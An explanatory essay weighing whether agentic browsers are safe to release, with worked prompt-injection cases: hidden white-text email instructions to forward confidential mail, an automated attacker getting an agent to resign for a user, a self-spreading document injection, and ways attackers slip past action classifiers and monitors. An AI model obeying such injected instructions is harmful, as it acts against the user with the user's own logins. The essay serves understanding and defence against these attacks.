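# Are layered safeguards enough to make agentic browsers safe to release?

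## What an agentic browser does and how a web page can hijack it

An agentic browser is a web browser, or an extension to one, in which an AI model carries out tasks that the user describes in ordinary language. The model reads pages, clicks, types and navigates for the user. Google's *The new era of browsing*, the January 2026 launch post for one such product, reports that testers used it to file expense reports, check whether they had paid their bills and speed up the renewal of their driving licences.

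The dispute over these products is about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in content the model reads to make it act for the attacker instead of the user. Anyone can publish a web page or send an email, so an agent that reads both will eventually read something hostile. Vendors respond with layered safeguards. They train the model to resist, scan what it reads, check what it is about to do, and sometimes ask the user to confirm. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, called prompt injection "far from a solved problem" in a November 2025 post. A month later, OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, wrote in *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) that the problem was unlikely ever to be fully solved. Both companies have continued to release agentic browsers to more people.

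### One task, step by step

Suppose a user types "Draft replies to the meeting requests in my email." The software sends the model this request along with the developer's standing instructions and a list of actions the model may call for, such as opening an address, clicking, typing or reading the current page. The model's output names one of those actions, in this case opening the mailbox, and the browser carries it out. Because the user has already signed in to the mail service in that browser, the service receives the same proof of identity as if the user had clicked, and it opens the inbox.

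The browser then passes the result back to the model, as page text or as a screenshot. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* likewise describes Claude calling a tool and receiving the content of the page or email as the tool's result. The model chooses its next action based on the request, its own earlier steps and the newly read text. It opens a message, reads it, opens another and starts a draft. The loop runs until the model decides the task is finished.

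The hidden instruction enters with the page content. In the example Anthropic gave in 2025, an email that looks like a vendor inquiry contains extra lines in white text. The user doesn't see them, but the model receives them with the rest of the text. They instruct it to forward every email containing the word "confidential" to an outside address before it writes the drafts. If the model complies, the browser forwards the emails as it would carry out any other action, and the user still gets the drafts. A model working from screenshots wouldn't see white text on a white page either, but attackers can hide instructions in other ways. Anthropic says its scanners look for manipulated images and deceptive interface elements, among other things.

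OpenAI published a demonstration of an attack on its own product. Its automated attacker, a model OpenAI had trained to find injections, put an email in a user's inbox with instructions to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. The user later asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply. While doing this, the agent came across the email, treated its text as authoritative, and resigned on the user's behalf instead of writing the reply. The attacker only needed a way to get text to the model, not access to the user's computer or password.

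### Data and orders in one stream

Conventional software keeps data and commands apart. A mail program treats a message as text to display, and unless the program has a bug, nothing written in the message can make it delete a folder. A language model has no such separation. It receives the user's request and the attacker's white text in a single sequence and produces a continuation. Developers can mark where a web page begins and ends, and they can train the model not to follow instructions between the marks. Better training makes the model ignore those instructions more often, but no mechanism guarantees that it will do so every time.

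George Chalhoub of University College London says the design "collapses the boundary between the data and the instructions" (Nolan, 2025, *Cybersecurity experts warn OpenAI’s ChatGPT Atlas is vulnerable to attacks*). OpenAI concedes much the same more cautiously, writing that the nature of prompt injection makes "deterministic security guarantees challenging".

Training is also difficult because much of what an agent reads is supposed to influence what it does. An email asking to move a meeting from Wednesday to Tuesday is a request from a third party, and the user wants the agent to take it into account. A web form consists largely of instructions about what to type where. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* prohibits "Completing instructions from emails or web content", whatever permissions the user has granted. Read literally, this rule would stop Claude from filling in a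 form. Presumably Anthropic means that Claude may act on what a page asks only where this serves the user's request. The model then has to judge intent on every page, and attackers write pages to make it judge wrongly.

### Acting with the user's own powers

A tricked chatbot may give its user a bad answer, but a tricked agentic browser can do more damage because it has user authority, meaning that it can act as the user through the user's logged-in sessions. "If attackers can trick the AI assistant, it is as if you were tricked," Srini Devadas of MIT told Nolan. The possible harms OpenAI lists include forwarding a sensitive email, sending money and deleting files in the cloud. According to Google's help page for the Chrome agent, *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse*, the agent can access the same sites as the user, including those where the user has signed in.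 Google also holds the user responsible for what the agent does during a task, including unexpected purchases.

A vendor can take this authority away, but the agent then cannot do tasks that need an account, such as drafting replies to email. Atlas, the browser that OpenAI launched in October 2025, had a logged-out mode, which OpenAI recommended for all other tasks. OpenAI's documentation for its *Codex Chrome extension* gives signed-in access as the reason to use the extension and directs users to a separate browser for public pages. Vendors can also withhold particular powers while leaving the user logged in. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas* (2025) lists several such limits, including that the agent could not download files or install extensions. At worst, a successful injection can therefore do roughly what the user could do in the same browser, except for whatever the vendor has blocked.

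An ordinary browser limits a hostile page far more tightly than an agentic one does. If a person has their bank open in one tab and a malicious site in another, the malicious site cannot read their balance, because every major browser enforces the same-origin policy, which keeps one website from reading another's data. An agent can read the malicious page, go to the user's bank or mailbox, and carry what it reads there back to the malicious site. The same-origin policy does not prevent this theft, because each step is one the browser would allow the user to take.

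Ordinary browsing is dangerous too, because browsers have bugs and people type their passwords into fake login pages. But Chalhoub says in Nolan that a victim using a normal browser had to take several actions before an attack succeeded, whereas an agent reads the hostile content and makes the decisions itself.

### How testers count successful attacks

Much of the argument depends on the attack success rate, which is the share of attacks in a test that made the agent do what the attacker wanted. The same test can yield several such rates, and they can differ widely, as an invented example shows.

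Testers build 10 scenarios, say an inbox with a poisoned message or a shop with a poisoned review, and attack each one 10 times. Of the 100 attacks, 20 succeed with the safeguards off and 3 succeed with all of them on. That 3% is the residual rate, the attack success rate that remains when every safeguard is working.

Suppose those 3 successes came in 3 different scenarios. The attempt-level rate, the share of all tries that succeed, is 3%. The scenario-level rate, the share of scenarios in which at least one try succeeds, is 30%. If all 3 successes had come in one scenario, the attempt-level rate would still be 3%, but the scenario-level rate would be 10%. The attempt-level rate describes the danger from one attack, and the scenario-level rate describes the danger from an attacker who may try 10 times. The second case is often more realistic, since sending a tenth email takes almost no effort.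 In this example, comparing one vendor's attempt-level rate with another's scenario-level rate could mislead by a factor of ten.

The success rate also depends on which tries are counted. In some runs the agent never opens the poisoned page, so the attack never reaches the model. If that happened in 40 of the 100 tries, the same 3 successes would be 3% of all tries but 5% of the 60 that reached the model. Anthropic counts only attacks that reached the model when it reports its rates.

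The success rate of attacks also depends on whether the attacker adapts. Testers can write 10 attacks in advance and run them in order whatever happens, but an adaptive attacker changes the next attempt after seeing how the defence responds. If 3% of fixed attacks still get past the defences, that figure is a poor guide to how many adaptive attacks would succeed. Anthropic and OpenAI have both built automated adaptive attackers. Anthropic gave its attacker 100 attempts per environment in the tests it published in November 2025. OpenAI let its attacker read the target model's reasoning, which outsiders cannot see.

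### What "release" can mean

A vendor can release an agentic browser in stages. In a limited preview, a restricted group uses it while the vendor watches for problems. In an opt-in beta, a wider group chooses to use a product the vendor still labels unfinished. At general availability, the vendor drops that label and offers the product to all its customers, or at least all paying ones. A feature that is on by default reaches people who never chose to use it.

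The last stage can apply to a setting inside a product as well as to a whole product. Users have to install Claude in Chrome themselves. But in the side panel that runs Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general computer work, automatic approval is the default, according to Anthropic's guide. A separate check, called an action classifier, compares each action with what the user asked for and approves most actions in the user's place. That default may matter more for safety than the name of the release stage, because it determines whether a person reviews an action before it happens.

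The main products appeared in this order:

- July 2025: Perplexity, a company known for its AI search engine, launches the Comet browser, according to Punto Informatico's *Comet di Perplexity traccia anche se si dice di no, la causa*.
- August 2025: Anthropic starts a pilot of Claude for Chrome, an extension to Google's browser.
- September 2025: Google introduces its Gemini assistant in Chrome as a floating window, by the account of ForkLog. It does not yet carry out tasks.
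- 21 October 2025: OpenAI launches ChatGPT Atlas on Mac computers worldwide, with the acting agent "in preview" for three of its paid plans.
- November 2025: Anthropic moves Claude for Chrome to beta and opens it to all subscribers on its Max plan.
- 28 January 2026: Google adds auto browse, which lets Gemini act on pages. Android Authority's *Chrome's latest feature lets you put your web browsing on autopilot* (2026) describes it as a preview for subscribers to the two dearest plans in the United States.
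- 26 August 2026: Anthropic makes the extension, now called Claude in Chrome, generally available on every paid plan.

In late 2026 all four companies still offer agentic browsing, though OpenAI has shut down Atlas. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI is shutting down its ChatGPT Atlas browser*, linked the decision to wider cuts to side projects. The browser stopped working on 9 August, and OpenAI moved its functions to the ChatGPT desktop app and a Chrome extension. International Business Times' *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT for Chrome So It Can Read Your Tabs* reported in October that the extension can fill in forms and send messages on sites where the user is signed in, that it is available on all ChatGPT plans, and that its store listing shows about 7 million users.

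Comet is still available, and Engadget's *Perplexity hit with class action lawsuit over Comet browser's privacy lapse* notes that it has since come to phones. Cubbins (2026) reported in *Perplexity just gave paying Comet subscribers another huge reason* that Comet's browser control has, since September, required a paid allowance that Perplexity calls Computer credits. Google has kept widening access to auto browse, and in early December extended it to a cheaper subscription in the United States and India, according to McNeal (2026) in *Chrome’s auto browse feature is coming to the cheaper AI Plus tier*. Labels such as "experimental" and "beta" are a poor guide to how many people a product exposes. Google still called its agent experimental as late as August, and Anthropic's permissions guide still had Claude "in beta in the Chrome browser" four days after the company announced general availability.

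Outsiders often have little public information about how safe an agent is. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) catalogued 30 widely used AI agents as they stood at the end of 2025. Five were browser-based, a class the index rates as higher-risk partly because such agents can run in the background and make transactions directly. Across all 30 agents, the index found no public information for 135 of 240 safety-related entries, and for only four agents had safety evaluations of the agent itself been published.

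People draw three different conclusions from this record. Some think release is justified because layered safeguards have made successful attacks rare enough that the benefits outweigh the remaining risk. Others think it is not, because adaptive attackers will find whatever gaps remain and one weakness may defeat several layers at once. A third group would permit release only with hard limits on what the agent can access, so that an injection that gets past every safeguard can do little harm.

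## The case for releasing them with layered safeguards

Vendors argue that a prompt injection has to get past several safeguards, that very few do, and that the product is worth the remaining risk. They do not claim that any one safeguard stops every attack. The strength of their argument depends on what each layer does to an actual attack. Anthropic has described its own layers in enough detail to trace an attack through them, such as its example of an email in which white text tells a model that is drafting replies to forward confidential messages to an outsider.

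### One hostile email, layer by layer

Permissions apply before the model reads anything. Anthropic's *Piloting Claude in Chrome*, the August 2025 post that announced the pilot, calls them the first line of defence, because the user can grant or revoke Claude's access to particular sites. Anthropic also blocks some kinds of site altogether. *Use Claude in Chrome safely*, its current safety page, lists adult and pirated-content sites, and adds that Claude asks permission before it opens a financial one. A company's administrator can also restrict the agent to an approved list of sites. None of this stops the email, because the user wants the agent to use the mailbox and anyone can send mail to it. Permissions would matter if the hidden lines sent the agent to the user's bank, but forwarding takes place inside the mail site, where the agent already has access.

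Anthropic also prohibits certain actions under every permission setting, including purchases, account creation and the permanent deletion of emails. The 2025 tests showed why deletion is included, when an email posing as an employer's notice about "mailbox hygiene" got Claude to delete the user's messages without asking. The list covers forwarding only through the rule against completing instructions from emails, which helps only if the model recognises where the instruction came from. Anthropic does not distinguish the prohibitions enforced in software from those the model has only learned to follow, which matters because an attacker may be able to talk the model out of the learned ones.

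The next safeguard is the model's own training. Anthropic plants injections in simulated web pages and uses reinforcement learning, which strengthens rewarded behaviour, to train Claude to spot and refuse them, even when they look official or urgent. The attacks come from a library that Anthropic builds from automated attackers, outside testers and the monitoring of real use. Any new attack that succeeds against a current model is added for the next round. If the white-text email resembles an attack in the library, Claude will probably ignore the hidden lines and write the drafts, but a new kind of attack has a better chance of getting through.

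A probe scans the email's text before the model reads it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes this arrangement in the company's coding agent, Claude Code. When the probe finds something that looks like an injection, the software passes the text to the model with a warning to distrust it and return to the user's request. In the browser, Claude may also check with the user before acting. The probe does not remove the email or end the task, but it makes the model more likely to refuse the hidden instructions. The attack can still succeed if the probe misses it or if the model obeys those instructions despite the warning.

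Suppose the model is fooled and calls for the forwarding. Under automatic approval, the action classifier examines that call before the browser carries it out. In Claude Code, the classifier receives only the user's messages and the actions the agent has called for. Anthropic strips out whatever the agent has read, so that hostile text can't reach the classifier, and the agent's explanations, so that a fooled agent can't argue for its action. Here the classifier hardly needs the email to see the mismatch, because the user asked for drafts and the agent has called for sending confidential mail to a stranger.

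The check has two stages. A quick filter, instructed to err on the side of blocking, makes a yes-or-no decision, and a slower pass then reasons about only the actions it flags. The second pass reduces false alarms, from 8.5% of ordinary actions to 0.4% in Anthropic's Claude Code test, but it also allows some dangerous actions that the filter had flagged. After a block, the agent looks for a safer route. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the system asks the user to step in.

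An attack can get past this layer when its action looks like the one the user requested. Suppose a user asks Claude to forward a contract to a new supplier, and a hostile email gives a false address for that supplier. Forwarding the contract to that address would be exactly the kind of action the user requested. A classifier without access to what the agent read often cannot identify where a detail came from, and Anthropic accepts this limitation. According to the safety page, the browser version of the classifier can also receive the latest screenshot. This provides context that the Claude Code design leaves out, but it also gives an attacker a possible way to put text in front of the classifier.

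Some actions still need the user's approval. Whatever the setting, Anthropic requires explicit permission before Claude enters potentially sensitive information into a site, grants an authorisation or modifies permission settings. It isn't obvious whether forwarding an existing email counts as entering sensitive information. OpenAI's rule would fit this attack better, since it designed its agents to ask before sending an email or completing a purchase. Atlas also paused on sensitive sites, such as those of financial institutions, to make sure the user was watching. Users will refuse to forward confidential mail to an unknown address if they read the request rather than clicking "allow" out of habit.

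Monitoring after release comes too late for this victim, whose emails have already gone. It can help protect other users, because developers can add a detected attack to the library and use it to improve later models and probes. But someone has to detect the attack first, and a user who saw only the requested drafts is unlikely to report anything.

### Who approves the action

The Cowork side panel has three approval settings. Automatic approval is the default, manual approval makes Claude pause before each action, and the third setting skips all approvals and runs no automatic check. The default seems to remove a safeguard because a person no longer approves each action, but Anthropic argues that this approval provided little protection.

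Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of Claude's plans, so they evidently can say no when they stop to read. Anthropic then hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The testers blocked 13.6% of these commands, while the action classifier blocked 89%. The testers got worse with fatigue, blocking about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

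This is good evidence against relying on a long run of prompts, but weaker evidence about browsers, because the testers were judging computer commands in an artificial environment with nothing of their own at stake. A request to send an email to a stranger is probably easier to recognise as wrong. Anthropic itself limits the data to Claude Code, and it had earlier called the change "arguably a regression" for someone who reviews every action carefully. It nevertheless announced in October 2026 that automatic approval would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans.

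### Google's separate vetting model

By December 2025, Google's Chrome design included a separate check on the agent's actions. In *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, Parker (2025) starts from the premise that the model planning the agent's steps is "inherently vulnerable" to injection because it must read untrusted pages. Google trains that model on known attacks and uses a technique called spotlighting, which directs it to prefer the user's instructions over the page's, but assumes that both defenses will sometimes fail.

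A second model, the User Alignment Critic, checks only whether each action the planner proposes serves the user's stated goal. It receives metadata about the action and no unfiltered web content. If the action doesn't serve the goal, the critic vetoes it and prompts the planner to try again. After repeated failures, the planner can hand control back to the user. If the hostile email led the planner to propose the forwarding, the critic would reject it as unrelated to drafting replies.

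Parker claims that the web cannot poison the critic "directly", but a page can still influence it indirectly, because the planner reads the page and then proposes the action that the critic judges. An attacker can still succeed by getting the planner to propose something plausible, as with the false supplier address.

Chrome also scans every page for injections while the planner works, and it can stop the agent from acting on flagged content, whereas Anthropic's probe issues a warning. Fixed rules require the agent to get confirmation before it visits sites listed as sensitive, such as banks, and before Chrome signs in with a saved password. For purchases and messages, Google says only that the agent "will try to pause". Google also limits which sites the agent may access during a task, a safeguard that doesn't depend on recognising an attack.

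In *Future Mode Part 2*, Berschadski (2026) restates the design for business customers and describes testing meant to make the defences "ironclad". Parker is more careful and concedes that the page scanner cannot flag everything that might influence the model. Google runs automated attacks against the agent and uses their success rate to guide its engineers. Neither post publishes that rate, so readers have to judge Google's case on the design.

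### OpenAI's automated attacker

OpenAI bases more of its case on speed. It wants to find attacks before criminals do and train the agent against them. To find them, it used reinforcement learning to train an automated attacker, which learns from its own successes and failures.

The attacker writes a candidate injection and submits it to a simulator. The simulator runs the browser agent as if it had come across that text during a task and returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions. The record shows how far the injection got and where the agent stopped following it, which is much more useful than a pass or fail. The attacker revises the text and tries again several times before settling on a final attack. OpenAI chose reinforcement learning because the harms it worries about, such as a bank transfer, may take many steps, and whether the attack has succeeded is clear only at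 the end.

According to OpenAI, the attacker learned to steer the agent through harmful tasks lasting tens or hundreds of steps. It also found strategies that had not appeared in OpenAI's human testing or in outside reports. The resignation-letter email was one of its attacks. OpenAI then trains new versions of the agent against the strongest attacks, giving priority to those that currently work. The records of successful attacks also reveal weak points outside the model, such as in monitoring or the standing instructions. By the time it described the system in December 2025, OpenAI had sent a retrained agent to every Atlas user.

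OpenAI also knows its own defences and has a great deal of computing power, which give it an advantage over outside attackers. But the December update responded to a new class of attacks on a browser that had been on sale for two months. Each such discovery is evidence that the loop works, and also that users have been running an agent with those weaknesses. The post doesn't give success rates from before or after the retraining, so it doesn't show how much the update helped. The Indian Express' *Could hackers use AI agents to spam your WhatsApp contacts?* quotes OpenAI as saying that protections it strengthened in Atlas also apply to the browser functions of the new ChatGPT app.

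### The arguments for release

Browser agents are useful because much work happens on sites that software can use only through a browser, such as the internal dashboards, legacy systems and vendor portals that Anthropic names. Berschadski gives the example of finance staff who log in to one billing site after another to collect invoices. OpenAI's Chrome extension has roughly 7 million users, which suggests that people want this. The size of the benefit is hard to estimate, and none of the launch and security posts discussed here measures how much time a browser agent saves.

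The vendors' main argument about risk is that no layer has to be perfect. Anthropic says its action classifier "doesn't need to be flawless to be valuable". To succeed, an injection has to evade the probe or work despite its warning, fool the model, and then produce an action that the classifier accepts as what the user wanted. If the model with its probe and the classifier each stop 90% of attacks, only 1% get past both, provided that attacks that get past the first defence are no more likely than others to get past the second. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 asserts that the two layers fail independently, which critics dispute.

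Anthropic also argues that its tests are harsher than real conditions. Its test attackers optimise directly against the test scenarios and get many tries at each, whereas a real attacker doesn't know exactly how the target is set up and risks detection with every attempt. This is a fair reply to the worry that an attacker whose first emails fail can easily send more. It is less convincing for attacks on public pages, because Anthropic warns in the same system card that one payload in a web page can compromise any agent that processes it. An attacker could therefore reach several users with a single attempt.

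The next argument is for staged release, which Anthropic made when it opened the pilot to 1,000 subscribers from a waiting list. Anthropic wrote that internal testing cannot fully reproduce how people browse, which sites they visit, or what form hostile content takes. A small release exposes few people to risk and yields examples for training. That seems right, but Anthropic asked for testers whose set-ups were not safety-critical or otherwise sensitive, and criminals had little reason to write attacks for 1,000 people. A pilot with few incidents is therefore better evidence of how the agent handles ordinary browsing than of how it will perform once millions use it.

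All three vendors also point to how fast they can respond. Parker cites Chrome's automatic updates and rewards of up to $20,000 for outsiders who demonstrate serious breaches. OpenAI's loop and Anthropic's attack library are based on the same idea. A vendor can change a model or classifier for all its users without waiting for each of them to act. This reduces how long a known attack keeps working, but it doesn't protect people who are hit before the vendor learns of the attack.

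OpenAI likens prompt injection to "scams and social engineering on the web", and Anthropic compared it to phishing emails. Both use the comparison to explain why the problem will persist and why defences must keep improving. Their defenders can go further and argue that people bank and shop online although nobody has abolished fraud, so a permanent risk is no reason to withhold a useful product. This is a good reply to anyone who demands zero risk, but it doesn't establish that the risk from agents is as small as the risk people already accept, or that victims could recover their losses as easily.

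The last argument is that people will use such agents anyway. Anthropic said in 2025 that it regarded browser-using AI as "inevitable" and that agents from others were already emerging, which made work on safeguards urgent. Anthropic has evidence for a narrower version of this argument. By its count, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks bypassed, so an automatic check that people leave on may protect them better than prompts they turn off. Defenders of release can extend the argument on vendors' behalf and say that if a cautious vendor stayed out, users would turn to less protected browsers. This is plausible, given how many products compete. But any vendor can believe its safeguards are better than its rivals', and the argument justifies release only if they really are.

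### From "meaningful risk" to "confidence"

The vendors openly argue for releasing a product with a known defect. OpenAI says prompt injection is unlikely ever to be fully solved, but claims that its response loop can still "materially reduce real-world risk". When Atlas launched, OpenAI's security chief recommended the logged-in mode for "well-scoped actions on very trusted sites", in a statement quoted by the software developer Simon Willison. Parker calls security for web agents "an emerging domain".

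Anthropic's position changed the most. In August 2025 it wrote that some vulnerabilities had to be fixed before general availability and that it wanted attack success rates "much closer to zero" before a wider release, but it gave no figure. By November, 1.4% of attacks succeeded against its best configuration in its own test, and Anthropic wrote that even a 1% rate "still represents meaningful risk". In the same post, it announced that the browser extension was available to every subscriber on the Max plan. It extended access to all other paid plans on 18 December.

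General availability in August 2026 therefore brought in no new class of customer. In the announcement, Anthropic dropped the reservations and introduced automatic approval, writing that its defences "give us the confidence" to take the step. It cited more resistant models, probes that cover more kinds of attack, and the action classifier, which was not among the browser safeguards it described in November. With these defences in place, no attack succeeded against Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in its newest test, which was a different test from November's. Against Fable 5, 0.3% of attacks succeeded, all in scenarios Anthropic rated low in severity. Anthropic added that prompt injection "remains a moving target".

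The two statements are compatible, since a company can think a 1% rate dangerous and a rate near zero acceptable. But Anthropic has not said what rate between the two is low enough, so an outsider can't check whether the product meets that threshold. Anthropic also used part of the improvement to loosen the restraints. The pilot blocked financial sites, and the current product opens them with the user's permission. Claude used to ask before it published anything or shared personal data, unless the user had chosen an experimental autonomous mode. Now a classifier approves most actions in the side panel by default.

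Anthropic still warns users that "the risk is not zero" and strongly advises against using the extension to manage financial accounts, handle contracts, process medical information or open work accounts that hold sensitive company data. That last warning presumably covers many of the internal dashboards and vendor portals in the launch announcement. Users also remain responsible for everything Claude does in the browser, including the messages it sends.

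## The case that any remaining attack rate is too high

Most critics of release accept that the vendors' safeguards stop many attacks. They object that this is the wrong standard when an attacker decides what the agent will face. Their case comes down to four premises and a conclusion:

1. A language model cannot reliably tell its user's orders from the text it is reading.
2. An attacker chooses what the agent reads and can try again, so a failure rate measures how long the attacker has to search, not how likely a user is to have bad luck.
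3. One page that works can hit every agent that reads it.
4. The agent has user authority, so a single success may do harm that nobody can undo.
5. Therefore a filter that stops most attacks is not a security boundary, meaning a rule that holds whatever the attacker sends.

No single critic puts the case in exactly this form. The premises come from different people, who also disagree about what follows for release.

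### Why the cure for SQL injection doesn't work here

In December 2025 David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), compared prompt injection with SQL injection, a much older problem, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. The NCSC is the government body that advises on computer security.

Many websites keep their records in a database and query it in a language called SQL. If a programmer builds each query by pasting in whatever a visitor typed, an attacker can type SQL that the database will run, and could read or change the entire database. Developers largely solved this problem with parameterised queries, which separate code from data instead of relying on filters to spot bad input. The programmer gives the database a command with a placeholder in it and supplies the visitor's text separately. Because the command is already fixed,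 the database treats the text as a value even if it is valid SQL.

A language model receives instructions and data in one stream, with nothing separating them. David C concludes that prompt injection may never be "totally mitigated" in the way SQL injection can be. The security writer Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan, quoted in Willison (2025), argue that attackers can exploit each proposed fix. For example, attackers can write their own delimiters when developers use delimiters to mark off data, or claim the higher rank when developers rank some instructions above others.

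The comparison also fails for a reason David C doesn't discuss. A name typed into a search box never needs to change the query, but an agent often has to act on requests in an email, so separating instructions from data would not be enough.

Willison's log, *163 posts tagged “prompt-injection”*, describes 2026 work by Charles Ye, Jasmine Cui and Dylan Hadfield-Menell on what they call role confusion. Developers wrap text in tags that show whether it comes from the user, the developer or the model's own reasoning. The researchers found that the style of the text influences models more than the tags do. When they reworded attack text so that it no longer resembled what normally appears inside a given tag, average attack success fell from 61% to 10%. In Willison's example, a user coaxes a forbidden answer out of a model, but a hostile page could presumably exploit the same weakness to hijack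 a browser.

Vendors reply that their models now fail very rarely. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded against Anthropic's Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios, and Anthropic's Boris Cherny, quoted by Willison (2026), called the model "very hard to prompt inject successfully". No one has clearly shown that the weakness must be permanent, either. When Schneier wrote in July 2026 that everyone knows general prevention is impossible, a reader objected that the paper he relied on was about something else and that other model designs might do better. If "reliably" means with a guarantee, the premise is secure, at least for current models, but it doesn't establish how often they fail.

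### Failure as a search cost

An attacker who faces a defence that fails once in 500 attempts can keep trying until an attack works, and then reuse it. If a car's brakes fail on one trip in 500, by contrast, nobody can choose which trip, and someone who rarely drives runs little risk.

If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the attacker needs 1/p attempts on average, and the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quoted results that allow a rough check. A single attempt against Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time, which would mean 500 attempts on average and about a 3% chance of success within 15. The measured rate within 15 attempts was 2.0%. For GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, the single-attempt rate was 3.1%, from which the formula predicts 38% within 15 attempts, but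 the measured rate was 20.0%. Repeated attempts therefore help an attacker a great deal, though less than the formula implies, probably because some test scenarios are much harder to break than others.

Repeated attacks have defeated earlier models. VentureBeat, citing Anthropic's own figures, reported that single attacks on Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, succeeded 17.8% of the time when the model operated a computer through a graphical interface. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. The same model resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. Neither test covered the browser extension.

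Vendors reply that attackers in the real world can't search so freely. A contest run by Fernando Irarrázaval supports them. *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant* (Willison, 2026) reports that contestants sent 6,000 emails to an assistant running on Opus 4.6, with explicit rules against acting on email content, and nobody extracted its secret. The flood of mail also led to a Google account suspension. David C adds that an attacker will probably need to refine an attack, so an operator who logs failed actions may notice it early.

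An attacker can buy the same product and rehearse on their own account, where no victim will see the failures, though the vendor might. They can also spread out their attempts, since one strange email to each of 500 people may not look suspicious the way 500 to one person would. A low attack success rate still means more effort for the attacker, but how much protection it gives depends on whether the rate holds against attackers who adapt.

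### Many agents reading the same page

A vendor's customers mostly run the same few models, so a page that fools one customer's agent has a good chance of fooling another's. Anthropic acknowledges this danger. Clive Robinson, commenting on Schneier's post, added that a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, are fixed between updates, so an attack that works keeps working until the vendor changes the weights.

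An injection can also spread by itself. Willison's log describes an attack that Håkon Måløy developed against Microsoft's Copilot in Word. Hidden instructions in a source document could get Copilot to copy them into the document it was writing, which then carried the attack to the next person who used it as a source. Microsoft had 144 days' notice before publication, and Willison reported no mitigation for the full class of attack. A browser agent that reads and sends email could spread an injection in a similar way.

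Vendors can answer this premise better than the one about orders and data, because one update can protect every customer. They are also more likely to notice an attack on thousands of people than an attack on one. And "every agent" is too strong, because users give their agents different tasks. The action classifier may miss an injection that tries to forward email while the agent is handling correspondence, but it should flag the attempt while the agent is comparing hotels. Still, one successful attack can have many victims before the update arrives.

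### One success with the user's logins

Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) warns that an agent without proper isolation exposes every service the user's browser can reach. David C advises developers to estimate the damage by assuming the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, had already warned about combining private data, untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside, and a logged-in browser agent has all three.

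Vendors reply that they block the agent from some actions and require the user to confirm others. OpenAI also advises users to give narrow instructions, because broad ones make it easier for hidden content to steer the agent. These measures limit what can go wrong, but many of the actions the agent can still take are hard to reverse, such as emailing confidential information to a stranger.

Willison doubts that users can be relied on to catch attacks that other safeguards miss. In August 2025 he wrote that it wasn't reasonable to expect them to make good decisions about these risks. A year later he accepted that Anthropic's automatic approval was better than asking people to click "OK" every few steps, although in March 2026 he had written that he remained unconvinced by protections that rely on AI, because they are "non-deterministic by nature".

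### What makes something a boundary

The conclusion that a filter isn't a security boundary follows almost directly from the first two premises. Real boundaries have holes too, but engineers can close them more reliably than retraining can. When a vendor trains a model against a particular attack, a differently worded version may still work. Willison's log includes an example of a real boundary from Anthropic's ordinary chat product, where a fixed rule restricts which web addresses Claude may open, to stop a hostile page from making it leak private data inside an address. Ayush Paul found a gap in the rule and obtained a user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic then removed the ability that made this possible, which closed that route however persuasive an attacker's text is.

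A useful product can be worth some risk, so a critic who opposes the release of agentic browsers needs a view about how much harm is tolerable. Some critics say only complete protection is acceptable, while others say the products aren't good enough yet, or aren't good enough to trust with logins.

### "Never" and "not yet"

Willison, who coined the term "prompt injection" in 2022, wrote in August 2025 that he expected the whole concept of an agentic browser extension to be "fatally flawed". Two days later, Anthropic announced its Claude for Chrome pilot and reported that safeguards had cut the attack success rate in autonomous mode from 23.6% to 11.2% across 123 test cases. Willison (2025), in *Piloting Claude for Chrome*, praised Anthropic's openness about the risks but called 11.2% "a catastrophic failure rate". He found it hard to imagine that releasing such agents could be a good idea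 without "100% reliable protection".

After Irarrázaval's contest in June 2026, Willison wrote that the laboratories' training did seem to make attacks much harder. He still advised against any production system in which an injection could do irreversible damage, because 6,000 failed attempts don't rule out success by a more sophisticated attacker. In August, Anthropic reported that in a test it had commissioned from Trajectory Labs, none of 720 attempts had succeeded against its newest models in Claude Code with automatic approval on. Thariq Shihipar, who works at Anthropic, joked that the post should have been called "defeating the lethal trifecta". Willison replied that he would love to believe it but wanted more independent confirmation, and that he preferred to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm.

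Later that month the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported a way to bypass the same safeguards. Willison (2026), in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, agreed with him that an agent that might attract attackers can only be run safely in a sandbox, a closed environment with restricted access. Three days later Willison added a correction saying that the model had never followed instructions from the hostile site, so this wasn't a classic prompt injection. These 2026 posts are about coding agents and an email assistant, so they aren't a new verdict on browsers. Willison now asks whether the damage is reversible, a standard that is easier to meet than complete protection.

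Schneier has moved in a similar direction. In August 2025 he wrote that there were "zero agentic AI systems that are secure against these attacks" (quoted in Willison, 2025). In a July 2026 post he still held that prevention was impossible in the general case, but added that "we are getting much better at blocking it in specific cases". He did not say in that post whether anyone should release an agentic browser.

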